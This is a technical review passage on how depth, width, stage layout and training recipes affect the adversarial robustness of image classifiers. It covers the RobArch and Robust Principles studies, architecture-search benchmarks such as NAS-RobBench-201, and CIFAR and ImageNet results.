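The experiments with ResNet-638 left open whether extra depth is worth a loss of width. Peng and colleagues tested this on ImageNet in two linked 2023 studies. In *RobArch* (January), they kept most networks near ResNet-50's 26 million parameters, so adding blocks to one stage required fewer blocks elsewhere or fewer channels. In *Robust Principles* (August), they sampled random networks with three to six stages and derived a rule for balancing width against depth.

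### Thirty-six ways to arrange the blocks

Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 networks for *RobArch*, too many for a multi-step attack, so they used the one-step recipe from *Fast is better than free*. It starts from a random point within the perturbation limit and takes one large step in the direction that raises the loss. Training lasted 15 epochs. Unless stated otherwise, the ImageNet scores below are accuracies under ten-step PGD at 4/255 on the full validation set.

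To study depth, they kept ResNet-50's channel counts and varied the number of blocks in each stage. They tried 36 settings, 8 with three stages, 22 with four, 5 with five and 1 with six. The table shows some of them, with FLOPs calculated from the layouts.

| Blocks per stage | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-4-6-3 (ResNet-50) | 25.6 | 3.8 | 56.09 | 30.43 |
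| 1-5-6-3 | 25.7 | 3.6 | 55.98 | 31.46 |
| 2-12-12-1 | 25.5 | 6.2 | 55.89 | 31.45 |
| 3-24-5-2 | 25.6 | 7.7 | 57.41 | 32.65 |
| 5-8-13-1 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 57.35 | 33.33 |
| 3-4-20 | 25.2 | 6.1 | 57.69 | 32.95 |
| 3-22-16 | 25.8 | 9.2 | 56.77 | 33.24 |
| 3-4-6-2-1 | 29.8 | 3.7 | 53.67 | 29.88 |

The best setting, 5-8-13-1, beat ResNet-50 by 2.90 points. It has two fewer blocks in the last stage, where each block holds about 4.5 million parameters, which frees enough parameters for 13 more blocks in the earlier stages.

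Peng and colleagues concluded that depth should increase over the first three stages, then drop in the last to less than a third of the third stage's depth. Only four of the 22 four-stage settings follow this rule. They average 32.7%, compared with 30.7% for the other 18.

The sharp drop has more support than the steady rise. Grouping the four-stage settings by the length of the last stage gives a regular pattern:

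| Blocks in the last stage | Number of settings | Average total blocks | Average robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 24 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 26 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 7 | 14 | 29.9 |

All four settings that follow the rule have a single block in the last stage. Two others also have a single block there, but their block counts don't rise steadily before it. Both scored 31.45%, so a steady rise may also help. But 3-24-5-2, with most of its blocks in the second stage, came third among the four-stage settings.

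The results for five and six stages are weak evidence about the effect of the number of stages itself, because each added stage uses so many parameters that few blocks fit in the budget. The six-stage network has just one block per stage, and its score of 20.00% mainly shows that six blocks are too few.

### The gain at equal FLOPs

The 5-8-13-1 network has 27 blocks, against 16 in ResNet-50, and needs about 60% more FLOPs. Under the same one-step recipe, ResNet-101 scored 33.90% with 7.6 billion FLOPs. Interpolating between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 suggests that an ordinary ResNet with as many FLOPs as 5-8-13-1 would score about 32.8%. At equal FLOPs, the lead of 5-8-13-1 shrinks from 2.9 points to about half a point. That ResNet would need roughly 38 million parameters, so the rearrangement saves more memory than computation.

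The distribution of blocks across stages still matters when the total numbers of blocks and parameters are fixed. The 2-12-12-1 and 5-8-13-1 networks both have 27 blocks and nearly the same number of parameters, but their scores differ by 1.88 points. The 1-5-6-3 network beat ResNet-50 by 1.03 points with one block fewer. *RobArch* gives one score per setting, but when Peng and colleagues later trained ResNet-50 three times, the standard deviation was only 0.15 points. Differences of a point or more are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

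*RobArch* favours four stages over three because the best networks of each kind are about equally robust, but the four-stage one needs far less computation. This is true when the three-stage network is 3-22-16, but another three-stage network, 3-4-20, needs about the same FLOPs as the four-stage 5-8-13-1 and scored only 0.38 points lower.

### Trading width for depth

Peng and colleagues next kept roughly the 5-8-13-1 proportions and made the whole network deeper and thinner, or shallower and wider. The number of channels in these networks grows by a factor of 1.5 from one stage to the next instead of doubling, and the 3×3 convolutions work on two separate groups of channels. All seven networks have between 25.2 and 25.7 million parameters. The FLOPs are rounded to the nearest half billion.

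| Blocks per stage | Output channels, stage 1 | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 4/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 768 | 6.5 | 54.28 | 29.10 | 11.83 |
| 2-4-7-1 | 648 | 8 | 57.25 | 31.52 | 13.59 |
| 4-6-10-1 | 576 | 9.5 | 57.08 | 32.32 | 14.46 |
| 5-8-13-1 | 512 | 9.5 | 57.24 | 33.05 | 15.36 |
| 8-12-20-2 | 424 | 10 | 57.74 | 33.15 | 14.87 |
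| 10-16-26-2 | 376 | 10 | 61.36 | 27.23 | 5.67 |
| 20-32-52-4 | 272 | 10.5 | 55.76 | 31.31 | 13.03 |

Robust accuracy rose by about four points from 1-2-4-1 to 8-12-20-2, but FLOPs also rose during most of that gain. Doubling the depth from 4-6-10-1 to 8-12-20-2 hardly changed FLOPs and raised robust accuracy by 0.83 points.

The 5-8-13-1 network in this series uses about 50% more computation than the version with ResNet-50's channel counts, because its first stage is twice as wide and its second is 1.5 times as wide. It scored 0.28 points lower. In a separate test at ResNet-50's original depth, slowing the growth in channels from 2 to 1.5 times per stage raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 32.04% but nearly doubled the FLOPs. Giving all four stages the same width took about five times ResNet-50's FLOPs and reached only 31.08%. Moving channels to the early stages therefore helped up to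 a point at the original depth, but did not help once the blocks had moved there too.

Whether extra depth or extra width helped more depended on the parameter budget. Peng and colleagues enlarged their best 26-million-parameter network, RobArch-S, to about 46 million parameters in two ways. A deeper 7-11-18-1 network scored 42.06%, while a wider one that kept the 5-8-13-1 depths scored 41.43%. Their FLOPs differ by less than 10%, so this is fairly clean evidence for depth, although it comes from single runs. At 104 million parameters, however, a widened 7-11-18-1 network scored 43.81%, while two deeper, thinner networks scored 43.09% and 42.85%. The best of these three was therefore both deeper and wider than RobArch-S.

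### Catastrophic overfitting and the one-step recipe

The 10-16-26-2 network's robust accuracy was almost six points lower than that of 8-12-20-2, while its clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. Peng and colleagues identify this as catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step training attack but not a longer one. They advise designers to deepen a network until this happens, then keep enough width for stable training. They also see an early sign of instability in 8-12-20-2, which scored 0.49 points below 5-8-13-1 at 8/255.

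Their own results make it doubtful that depth alone caused the collapse. The 20-32-52-4 network is twice as deep and even thinner, but it did not collapse. A network with 10-16-26-2 blocks and 104 million parameters also trained normally. An ordinary ResNet-50, however, collapsed to below 1% robust accuracy when they replaced the 7×7 filters of its first convolution with 3×3 or 5×5 filters.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 also link catastrophic overfitting to other causes. *Fast is better than free* reports that an overly large attack step can trigger it, and that some learning-rate schedules and training lengths make it more likely. *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports that WRN-34-10 needed stronger protection against it than a smaller 18-layer network, and suggests that its larger number of filters made it more vulnerable. Widening a network may therefore cause trouble, as thinning it can.

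Random variation between runs may also have contributed to the drop at 10-16-26-2. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained an 18-layer network three times on CIFAR-10 with random-start one-step attacks, and the standard deviation of its AutoAttack accuracy was 5.33 points, about the size of that drop. ResNet-50 was much steadier on ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is smaller, but it may be further from collapse. Repeating the 10-16-26-2 run would show whether that network fails consistently.

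More recent work suggests that a different training recipe could remove this limit. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed an 18-layer network through a collapse on CIFAR-10, in which robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch. Moving from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness, so the loss put almost no pressure on the weights to move back.

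Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on validation images drops. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. But the remedy depends on extra loss terms that keep the averaged weights robust, and it failed with the simplest one-step method. It might not work with the *RobArch* recipe unless the loss changed as well.

Extreme depth did not help at this budget, even when training did not collapse. The 20-32-52-4 network scored 1.84 points below the best in its series, and its clean accuracy was also low. It may have needed more than 15 epochs. Xie and Yuille reported no collapse even at 638 layers, but they used a multi-step attack and didn't narrow their networks to save parameters. Training 10-16-26-2 and 20-32-52-4 with several attack steps and a longer schedule would show how much of the depth limit is due to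 the training recipe.

### The width-to-depth ratio

In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues replaced specific block counts with a single ratio for a network of $n$ stages:

$$\text{width-to-depth ratio} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

Here $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ is the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions. The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 3, 4 and 6 blocks, and their 3×3 convolutions have 64, 128 and 256 channels. The ratios $W_i/D_i$ are 21.3, 32 and 42.7, and their average is 32.

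Peng and colleagues sampled networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels, and trained them with the one-step recipe. Both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio of width to depth rose, though training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. For the most accurate tenth of the networks at each of three perturbation limits, the ranges of ratios overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5. By this measure, ResNet-50 is much too wide for its depth.

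The CIFAR-10 networks built on the 7:3 rule fall within this range. WRN-A1, for example, has a ratio of 10.9, compared with 35 for WRN-70-16 and 60 for WRN-28-10. Two teams using different data sets, training attacks and numbers of stages arrived at similar shapes, which is better evidence for deep, narrow networks than either study alone.

The ratio is only a rough guide to an individual network, because it is an average of quotients and one very short stage can dominate it. The 5-8-13-1 network with ResNet-50's channels has a ratio of 16.2, outside the recommended range. A 1-1-15-1 network from the same experiment has a ratio of 70 but still beat ResNet-50 by about a point.

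The formula also leaves out the last stage, because Huang, Wang and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that shrinking it helps. The *RobArch* depth settings support that choice on ImageNet, but the ratio does not determine how small the last stage should be. For example, WRN-34-10 and the more robust 10-10-4 network both have a ratio of 48, because they differ only in the last stage.

The study's way of counting channels is also a problem. The largest *RobArch* network has 128, 256, 504 and 1,008 channels in its 3×3 convolutions, divided into two groups. *Robust Principles* lists a network with the same depths, parameter count and scores but widths of 64, 128, 252 and 504, apparently counting only one group. Its stated ratio is 11.6, but the formula as written gives 23.2.

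How channels are counted matters most near the point of collapse. The failed 10-16-26-2 network has a ratio of 8.8 if all its channels count and 4.4 if only one group does. A designer who applied the formula literally to a network with two groups could therefore choose that shape and believe it safe. Ordinary wide residual networks have no such groups, so their ratios are unambiguous.

### The share of the gain due to proportions

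Peng and colleagues then combined the new proportions with three other changes to ResNet-50. They widened the stem (the layers before the first stage) and moved one of its downsampling steps into the first stage. They added squeeze-and-excitation, an attention block similar to the channel-weighting module in the RobustResNets, and replaced ReLU with SiLU. The table shows the effect of adding the changes in order under the one-step recipe, averaged over three training runs.

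| Change added | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain in robust accuracy (points) | Share of total gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 56.05 | 30.59 | | |
| Depth and width | 57.85 | 33.87 | 3.28 | 36 |
| Stem | 58.00 | 34.90 | 1.03 | 11 |
| Attention block | 60.22 | 36.43 | 1.53 | 17 |
| SiLU | 62.02 | 39.65 | 3.22 | 36 |

Changing the proportions accounts for just over a third of the 9.06-point gain, about as much as the new activation function. The order of the changes may inflate this share, since later changes can overlap with earlier ones. For example, moving the reduction in resolution gained 2.49 points when it was the only change to ResNet-50, but the entire stem change added only 1.03 points after the proportions had changed.

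The "depth and width" step also covers more than depth and width. Its parameter count and score closely match those of a network in *RobArch* that combines the 5-8-13-1 depth setting with grouped convolutions. In that paper, the depth setting alone gained 2.90 points, and the grouping and new channel counts added 0.61. The combined network, like 5-8-13-1, needs about 60% more FLOPs than ResNet-50. Its lead over an ordinary ResNet with equal FLOPs would be closer to one point than three.

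Peng and colleagues checked the one-step recipe by retraining three networks with a multi-step attack: ResNet-50, a version with every change up to the attention block, and the finished RobArch-S. Under ten-step PGD, the successive gains were 6.01 and 2.52 points, compared with 6.18 and 3.27 under the one-step recipe. The one-step results were therefore a good guide to the larger improvements. But neither modified network differed from ResNet-50 only in its proportions, and none of the three was close to the depth limit.

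Under AutoAttack, the multi-step versions of ResNet-50 and RobArch-S scored 34.96% and 44.14%. The two larger RobArch networks scored 46.26% and 48.94%, compared with 39.78% for ResNet-101 and 42.00% for a double-width ResNet-101. *Robust Principles* reports the same scores for its three modified ImageNet networks as those of the three RobArch networks, so they are almost certainly the same networks under new names and don't provide a second test of the design.

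### CIFAR tests and the modified WRN-70-16

*Robust Principles* adds new evidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where Peng and colleagues applied all the changes to networks with 26 to 267 million parameters. The modified WRN-70-16 has 30, 31 and 10 blocks with 216, 432 and 864 channels, which gives a width factor of 13.5 in every stage and a width-to-depth ratio of 10.6. The table shows selected AutoAttack results.

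| Network | Training | CIFAR-10, before and after (%) | CIFAR-100, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | 48.45, 51.96 | 23.64, 25.14 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79, 52.10 | 25.47, 25.68 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated images | 61.66, 65.11 | 34.26, 37.24 |
| WRN-34-12 | 1 million generated images | 62.83, 65.71 | 35.67, 37.73 |
| WRN-70-16 | Ordinary adversarial training | 50.19, 52.13 | 23.99, 25.17 |
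| WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images | 65.02, 66.33 | 37.77, 38.73 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.69, 71.07 | |

The modified network was more robust in all 27 comparisons across the two data sets, so the combined changes almost certainly help. Peng and colleagues describe the gains as one to three points, but ten of the 27 are below one point. With a million generated images, the gain on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.45 points for WRN-28-10 to 1.31 for WRN-70-16.

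Their baselines may exaggerate the benefit. Wang and colleagues, who developed the recipe with generated images, had reported higher scores for the unmodified networks with a million images and the same number of epochs. The modified WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 score only 1.76 and 0.79 points higher than those networks.

The modified networks also use more computation. If the stages work at the usual CIFAR resolutions, the modified WRN-70-16 needs about 60 billion FLOPs, over 50% more than the original, and the modified WRN-28-10 needs nearly twice as many as its original. The modified WRN-28-10 still scored slightly higher than the team's own unmodified WRN-70-16, 65.11% to 65.02%, with about a quarter of the FLOPs and a seventh of the parameters.

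The CIFAR results don't separate out the gain from the proportions, because every modified network also has the new stem, attention blocks and activation function. Only the attention block was tested separately. It raised WRN-22-10 from 48.38% to 49.13% with ordinary adversarial training, about a quarter of the 2.92 points gained by all the changes together. The rest could come from any of the other changes. Each change's share of the gain on ImageNet may not hold on CIFAR, since the effects of attention blocks and activation functions differ between data sets.

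With 50 million generated images, the full set of changes raised WRN-70-16's accuracy by 1.39 points under PGD-20 but only 0.38 points under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gain amounts to 38 test images, and two runs of the same network could differ by that much.

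## Architecture searches and released tables of robust networks

Researchers derived the rules for dividing depth and width by picking a family of networks and comparing its members. Neural architecture search automates that work with a program that generates candidate networks, estimates how good each one is and keeps the best. Most searches for robust networks design a cell, a small graph of operations such as convolutions and pooling, and then stack copies of it. They vary the wiring inside the cell but usually fix the number of cells and channels in each stage, so they provide little evidence about where a network's capacity should go.

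### Depth and width inside a cell

The architecture search *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) found no clear relationship between a network's depth or width and its robustness, which appears to contradict the studies of hand-designed networks. Huang, Lu and colleagues cite this finding as part of the disagreement their study set out to resolve.

The two teams use "depth" and "width" differently. Mok and colleagues compared 12 cells. They measured depth as the number of connections on the longest path through a cell, which ranged from two to four, and width as how much of the cell connects directly to its inputs. Neither measure counts the blocks or channels in a stage.

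Each network's score is the harmonic mean of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD-20, after adversarial training. Five of the 12 networks have the same depth and width by these definitions, yet their scores run from 59.53 to 66.01, almost the full range of the table. Depth and width in this sense therefore don't determine robustness, but this isn't evidence against the wide residual network grids, which varied something else.

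The same table does show a link with size. The six networks with at least 3.4 million parameters all scored above 64, and the six with at most 3.0 million all scored below 62. But the larger networks also have more separable convolutions (which need less computation because they filter each channel separately before mixing them), and four of the smaller ones came from a different search procedure.

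### Capacity in RobNet

In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained one large network that contained every candidate architecture, drew 1,000 smaller networks from it and fine-tuned each for three epochs. Robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of convolutions in the cell. In cells with ten or fewer convolutions, placing more of them between neighbouring nodes instead of on connections that skip nodes also helped. This is weak evidence in favour of depth, because convolutions between neighbouring nodes run one after another.

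Guo and colleagues then trained a few of their designs, called RobNets, in full. Three of them, with 4.41, 5.66 and 6.89 million parameters, reached 48.32%, 49.13% and 49.44% accuracy under PGD-20. Enlarging the third to 33.42 million parameters raised its clean accuracy by 7.12 points but its robust accuracy by only 1.09, to 50.53%. The enlargement added both channels and cells, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of width and depth.

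Another network, RobNet-free, has cells that can differ from one another. It has 5.49 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the enlarged network, but scored 52.74%, which is 2.21 points higher. This fits the stage studies' finding that arrangement can matter more than size. But the search could change the wiring of every cell, so the gain may not come from moving capacity between stages.

### Searches that start from the stage findings

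Some later searches assume the findings of the stage studies. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) allows different cells at different positions in the network, citing the 2021 finding that the effects of depth and width vary by position. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) searches for compressed versions of WRN-46-14 and WRN-70-16. It cites earlier work for the claim that more capacity does not necessarily help, especially in the last stage. Good results from either method would be weak evidence for a small last stage, because the search also changes many other things.

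Huang, Wang and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test on a network found by architecture search. They narrowed the last stage of a DARTS network from 288 channels to 116, and the network lost no robustness.

### NAS-RobBench-201

A released table of trained networks lets other researchers look up results that would take too much computation to reproduce. The largest such table described here is NAS-RobBench-201, from *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covers all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard search space, where each cell has six connections, each carrying one of five operations.

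Wu, Liu and colleagues trained every network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16-pixel images. They used three random seeds for each network and dataset, for a total of about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 processor-hours. Training lasted 50 epochs and used seven-step PGD at 8/255. They then attacked the networks with a one-step attack (FGSM) and PGD-20, each at 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255.

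All the networks have the same stages, with the same number of cells and channels, so the table contains no evidence on stage depth, stage width or the size of the last stage. It provides evidence on capacity only within the cell. The ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 have a 3×3 convolution on most of their connections, which is consistent with what Guo and colleagues found.

Ranking the networks in the table by accuracy under FGSM gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy under PGD-20, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Ranking them by clean accuracy gives a correlation of 0.985 with the PGD-20 order. A simple search that picked networks by clean accuracy ended at 47.8% accuracy under PGD-20 on average. The same search guided by PGD-20 reached 48.1%, and the best network in the table has 48.2%.

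These correlations are high partly because the search space includes very poor networks, which rank at the bottom on every measure. Wu, Liu and colleagues note that the rankings by clean and robust accuracy agree less well near the top. A correlation of 0.998 over thousands of networks can therefore still leave many errors in ranking pairs of good networks that differ by half a point, and these are the comparisons that matter for depth and width.

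### Rankings by PGD and AutoAttack

Mok and colleagues provide a small test of how well accuracy under PGD-20 predicts accuracy under AutoAttack when networks share a training recipe. They trained seven networks on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD, and also trained each one without a defence. RACL and PDARTS are other searched networks.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | PGD-20, adversarially trained (%) | AutoAttack, adversarially trained (%) | FGSM, undefended (%) |
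|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | 4.2 | 53.07 | 50.05 | 55.91 |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 | 52.09 | 48.56 | 36.99 |
| PDARTS | 3.4 | 51.32 | 48.52 | 54.51 |
| RACL | 3.6 | 50.62 | 47.64 | 52.38 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 50.49 | 47.46 | 45.51 |
| DARTS | 3.3 | 50.45 | 46.79 | 50.56 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 45.86 | 43.22 | 50.71 |

PGD-20 and AutoAttack rank the seven adversarially trained networks in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between them are less reliable. RobNet-free leads PDARTS by 0.77 points under PGD-20 and by 0.04 under AutoAttack, while DenseNet-121 leads DARTS by 0.04 under PGD-20 and by 0.67 under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy drops by between 2.6 and 3.7 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, depending on the network, so a lead of less than a point under PGD-20, such as those in the 2021 depth grid, could easily vanish or reverse under AutoAttack.

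The order in the last column is very different. RobNet-free is the weakest of the seven networks without a defence but the second strongest after adversarial training. The rank correlation between the undefended FGSM scores and the AutoAttack scores is only about 0.3.

### The objection in NERO-Net

In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço search for architectures without adversarial training, which they argue hides what an architecture contributes by itself. They also point out that the earlier studies mostly cover one family, residual networks.

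The evolutionary search started from NSGA-Net, a network that an earlier search had found, and made small random changes to its layers and connections. Each of five runs went through 100 generations of four new candidates. Every candidate trained on ordinary images for at most 30 minutes, and its score combined clean accuracy with accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. Valentim and colleagues chose this weak attack because a stronger one would bring every undefended candidate close to zero, leaving no basis for selecting among them.

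They then trained the winning network and NSGA-Net ten times each, with and without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under attack as a share of the images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so it is higher than robust accuracy as other papers report it.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | NSGA-Net, undefended (%) | NERO-Net, undefended (%) | NSGA-Net, adversarially trained (%) | NERO-Net, adversarially trained (%) |
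|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.55 | 93.47 | 84.89 | 84.08 |
| FGSM | 39.73 | 47.88 | 64.93 | 60.09 |
| PGD-20 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 50.75 | 44.69 |
| AutoAttack | | | 47.13 | 40.40 |

Without a defence, the new network beat NSGA-Net by about eight points under FGSM. PGD-20 defeated both almost completely, and Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call the undefended network robust. After adversarial training, NSGA-Net led by 6.73 points under AutoAttack. Over all test images, the new network's robust accuracy was 33.96%, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net.

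Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training recipe may have held their network back. It has 26.72 million parameters, about eight times as many as NSGA-Net, and may need longer training or different settings. This is plausible, and they have some early evidence that tuning the training settings helps undefended networks. After adversarial training, the new network also led by about ten points against perturbations limited in total (Euclidean) size rather than in the change to each pixel value. But against the threat that the search had targeted, it was clearly worse with a defence, although it had looked better without one.

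The objection is right about attribution, but the results give no reason to think that a ranking made without adversarial training would be more useful to people who intend to train adversarially.

### Deeper undefended networks

Other work without adversarial training finds that depth harms robustness. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested classifiers that sort network traffic into benign connections and various kinds of attack. They built five networks with one to five hidden layers and varied the number of input features from 12 to 123, the activation function and the use of dropout, for about 2,200 configurations. They attacked these classifiers with FGSM, PGD and BIM, a multi-step attack much like PGD but without the random start.

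The average attack success rate rose with every added layer under all three attacks. The trend held for each of three activation functions, though ReLU networks were much harder to attack. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the ReLU result to gradient masking, in which ReLU's zero slope for negative inputs leaves the attack without a gradient to follow. If they are right, the low success rate is partly due to the weakness of the attacks, and a gradient-free method such as Square Attack might still find damaging perturbations.

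They also report that an undefended network with one hidden layer and 30 features resisted attack better than adversarially trained networks with four and five hidden layers. At the largest perturbation, attacks on the shallow network succeeded less than 30% of the time, against more than 50% and 60% for the deeper ReLU networks. However, the deeper networks used all 123 features, and the comparison includes no adversarially trained shallow network, so it can't show whether depth remains a disadvantage under adversarial training.

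*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports a similar tendency in untrained networks with random weights, where sensitivity to an attack grew roughly exponentially with depth and extra channels made little difference. Ordinary training made the networks far more sensitive overall, but the growth with depth then looked closer to logarithmic.

### Why these results don't carry over

Adversarially trained residual networks behave differently, probably for several reasons. On ImageNet, their robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, and on CIFAR-10 the deeper network of the 2020 matched pair was more robust.

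The intrusion task is easy. With 30 or more features, even one hidden layer classified clean traffic almost perfectly, so further layers could improve little and mainly add sensitivity. Adversarial training on images is much harder to fit, as the small networks of Mądry and colleagues showed, so extra capacity can help more. Adversarial training also penalizes sensitivity directly, whereas nothing in an undefended network's training discourages later layers from amplifying a small change in the input.

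The networks also differ greatly in depth. The effect of going from one hidden layer to five is weak evidence about the effect of going from 28 layers to 70, especially in networks with shortcuts. elShehaby and Matrawy stress that traffic data, with its few, structured features, differs fundamentally from images. Even among image classifiers, the robustness ranking of undefended networks depends on the task. *On Adversarial Robustness* found that searched networks resisted weak attacks better than hand-designed ones on small data sets, but that the order reversed as the data set or the task grew.

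Wu, Liu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They compared their table of adversarially trained networks with an earlier table of the same architectures after ordinary training. The comparison shows how well each result from ordinary training predicts accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training.

| Measured on undefended networks | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
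|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.382 |

Accuracy under PGD is by far the worst predictor, although it seems the most relevant measure. This is probably because undefended networks classify almost nothing correctly under PGD, so their ranking depends on tiny differences. Accuracy under FGSM is a much better predictor, which supports its use in the NERO-Net search, but clean accuracy is better still. The two networks in the NERO-Net study fit this pattern, since NSGA-Net had the higher clean accuracy without a defence and the higher robust accuracy with one.

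## How training recipes confound architecture comparisons

Switching from one version of adversarial training to another can change a network's score by more than most of the architectural differences at issue. This affects comparisons between papers. Training every network the same way does not always remove the problem, because the best recipe depends partly on the architecture.

### Recipe changes on a fixed network

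Before settling on a final recipe in 2020, Gowal and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time while keeping the network fixed at WRN-28-10. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 without extra images, using the same attacks as their depth and width grid.

| Change to the default recipe | Robust accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80 | |
| No weight decay | 45.74 | −5.06 |
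| RandAugment (random distortions of the training images) | 47.37 | −3.43 |
| Cosine schedule (learning rate falls smoothly, not in steps) | 47.49 | −3.31 |
| 4 attack steps instead of 10 | 47.91 | −2.89 |
| 100 epochs instead of 200 | 49.89 | −0.91 |
| Batch size of 512 instead of 128 | 51.68 | +0.88 |
| Training limit of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | 51.81 | +1.01 |
| TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training | 51.91 | +1.11 |
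| Weight averaging, best setting | 52.31 | +1.51 |

In the grid, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20 multiplied the parameters by seven and gained 2.44 points. Four of the recipe changes caused larger losses than that gain. The matched pair in the same grid, WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, differed by 0.96 points, about the same as the effect of changing the batch size.

Few researchers would leave out weight decay altogether, so the largest figure exaggerates the problem, but the other figures come from ordinary choices. The weight averaging result is the best of nine settings, so it slightly overstates the gain, but the three slowest averages all gained at least 1.3 points.

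The effects also depend on the data. With 500,000 extra images, WRN-28-10 lost only 0.54 points with the cosine schedule. The best batch size rose from 512 to 1,024, and the best training length from 200 to 400 epochs.

### Inconsistent settings across papers

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings used by 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. The methods trained for 30 to 300 epochs, with batch sizes of 32 to 256. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only two stopped training early to avoid robust overfitting.

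The differences in weight decay look minor, but they have a large effect. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with each of the three values:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 5.76 points, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who checked only clean accuracy would therefore not notice a poor choice of weight decay. Networks with less weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Overfitting doesn't explain the whole difference, since a weight decay of 0.0005 was still best when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began.

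Weight decay mattered less in two faster forms of adversarial training than in the ordinary form. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 1.07 points with one and 1.42 with the other, compared with 3.47 with the ordinary form. The effect of one setting therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

These results strengthen the suspicion that low weight decay held back the full-width networks in the stage experiments. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) and Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) both used a weight decay of 0.0002. Raising it to 0.0005 improved the standard WRN-34-10 by 4.52 points under ten-step PGD, twice the gain from narrowing the last stage, which was measured under PGD-20. The narrowed network might improve as much with the same change.

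### Why a shared recipe can favour one shape

Training every network with the same recipe removes the differences between papers, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Let $R(a,r)$ be the robust accuracy of architecture $a$ under recipe $r$, and let $R^*(a)$ be its accuracy under the recipe that suits it best. The shortfall $s(a) = R^*(a) - R(a,r)$ is what the architecture loses by using the shared recipe. The measured difference between two architectures is then

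$$R(a,r) - R(b,r) = \big[R^*(a) - R^*(b)\big] + \big[s(b) - s(a)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference a designer wants to know, and the second is the error the recipe introduces. This error is zero if the shared recipe hurts both architectures equally, however poor the recipe is, but a recipe tuned for one architecture will usually hurt the other more.

Pang and colleagues' results for WRN-34-10 and the wider WRN-34-20 show how large the error can be. They varied weight decay and whether batch normalization used the current batch's statistics or stored averages while they generated the adversarial training examples. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

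| Loss and normalization | WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 at decay 0.0002 (%) | Lead of wider network (points) | WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 at decay 0.0005 (%) | Lead of wider network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, current batch | 48.72, 49.03 | 0.31 | 52.19, 53.26 | 1.07 |
| TRADES, current batch | 50.94, 51.18 | 0.24 | 53.83, 54.22 | 0.39 |
| TRADES, stored averages | 51.54, 50.59 | −0.95 | 53.80, 54.39 | 0.59 |

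In the last row, WRN-34-10 loses 2.26 points with the lower weight decay and WRN-34-20 loses 3.80. The second bracket is therefore −1.54 points, which turns the wider network's 0.59-point lead into a 0.95-point deficit. Researchers who used only the lower value would conclude that doubling the width does harm.

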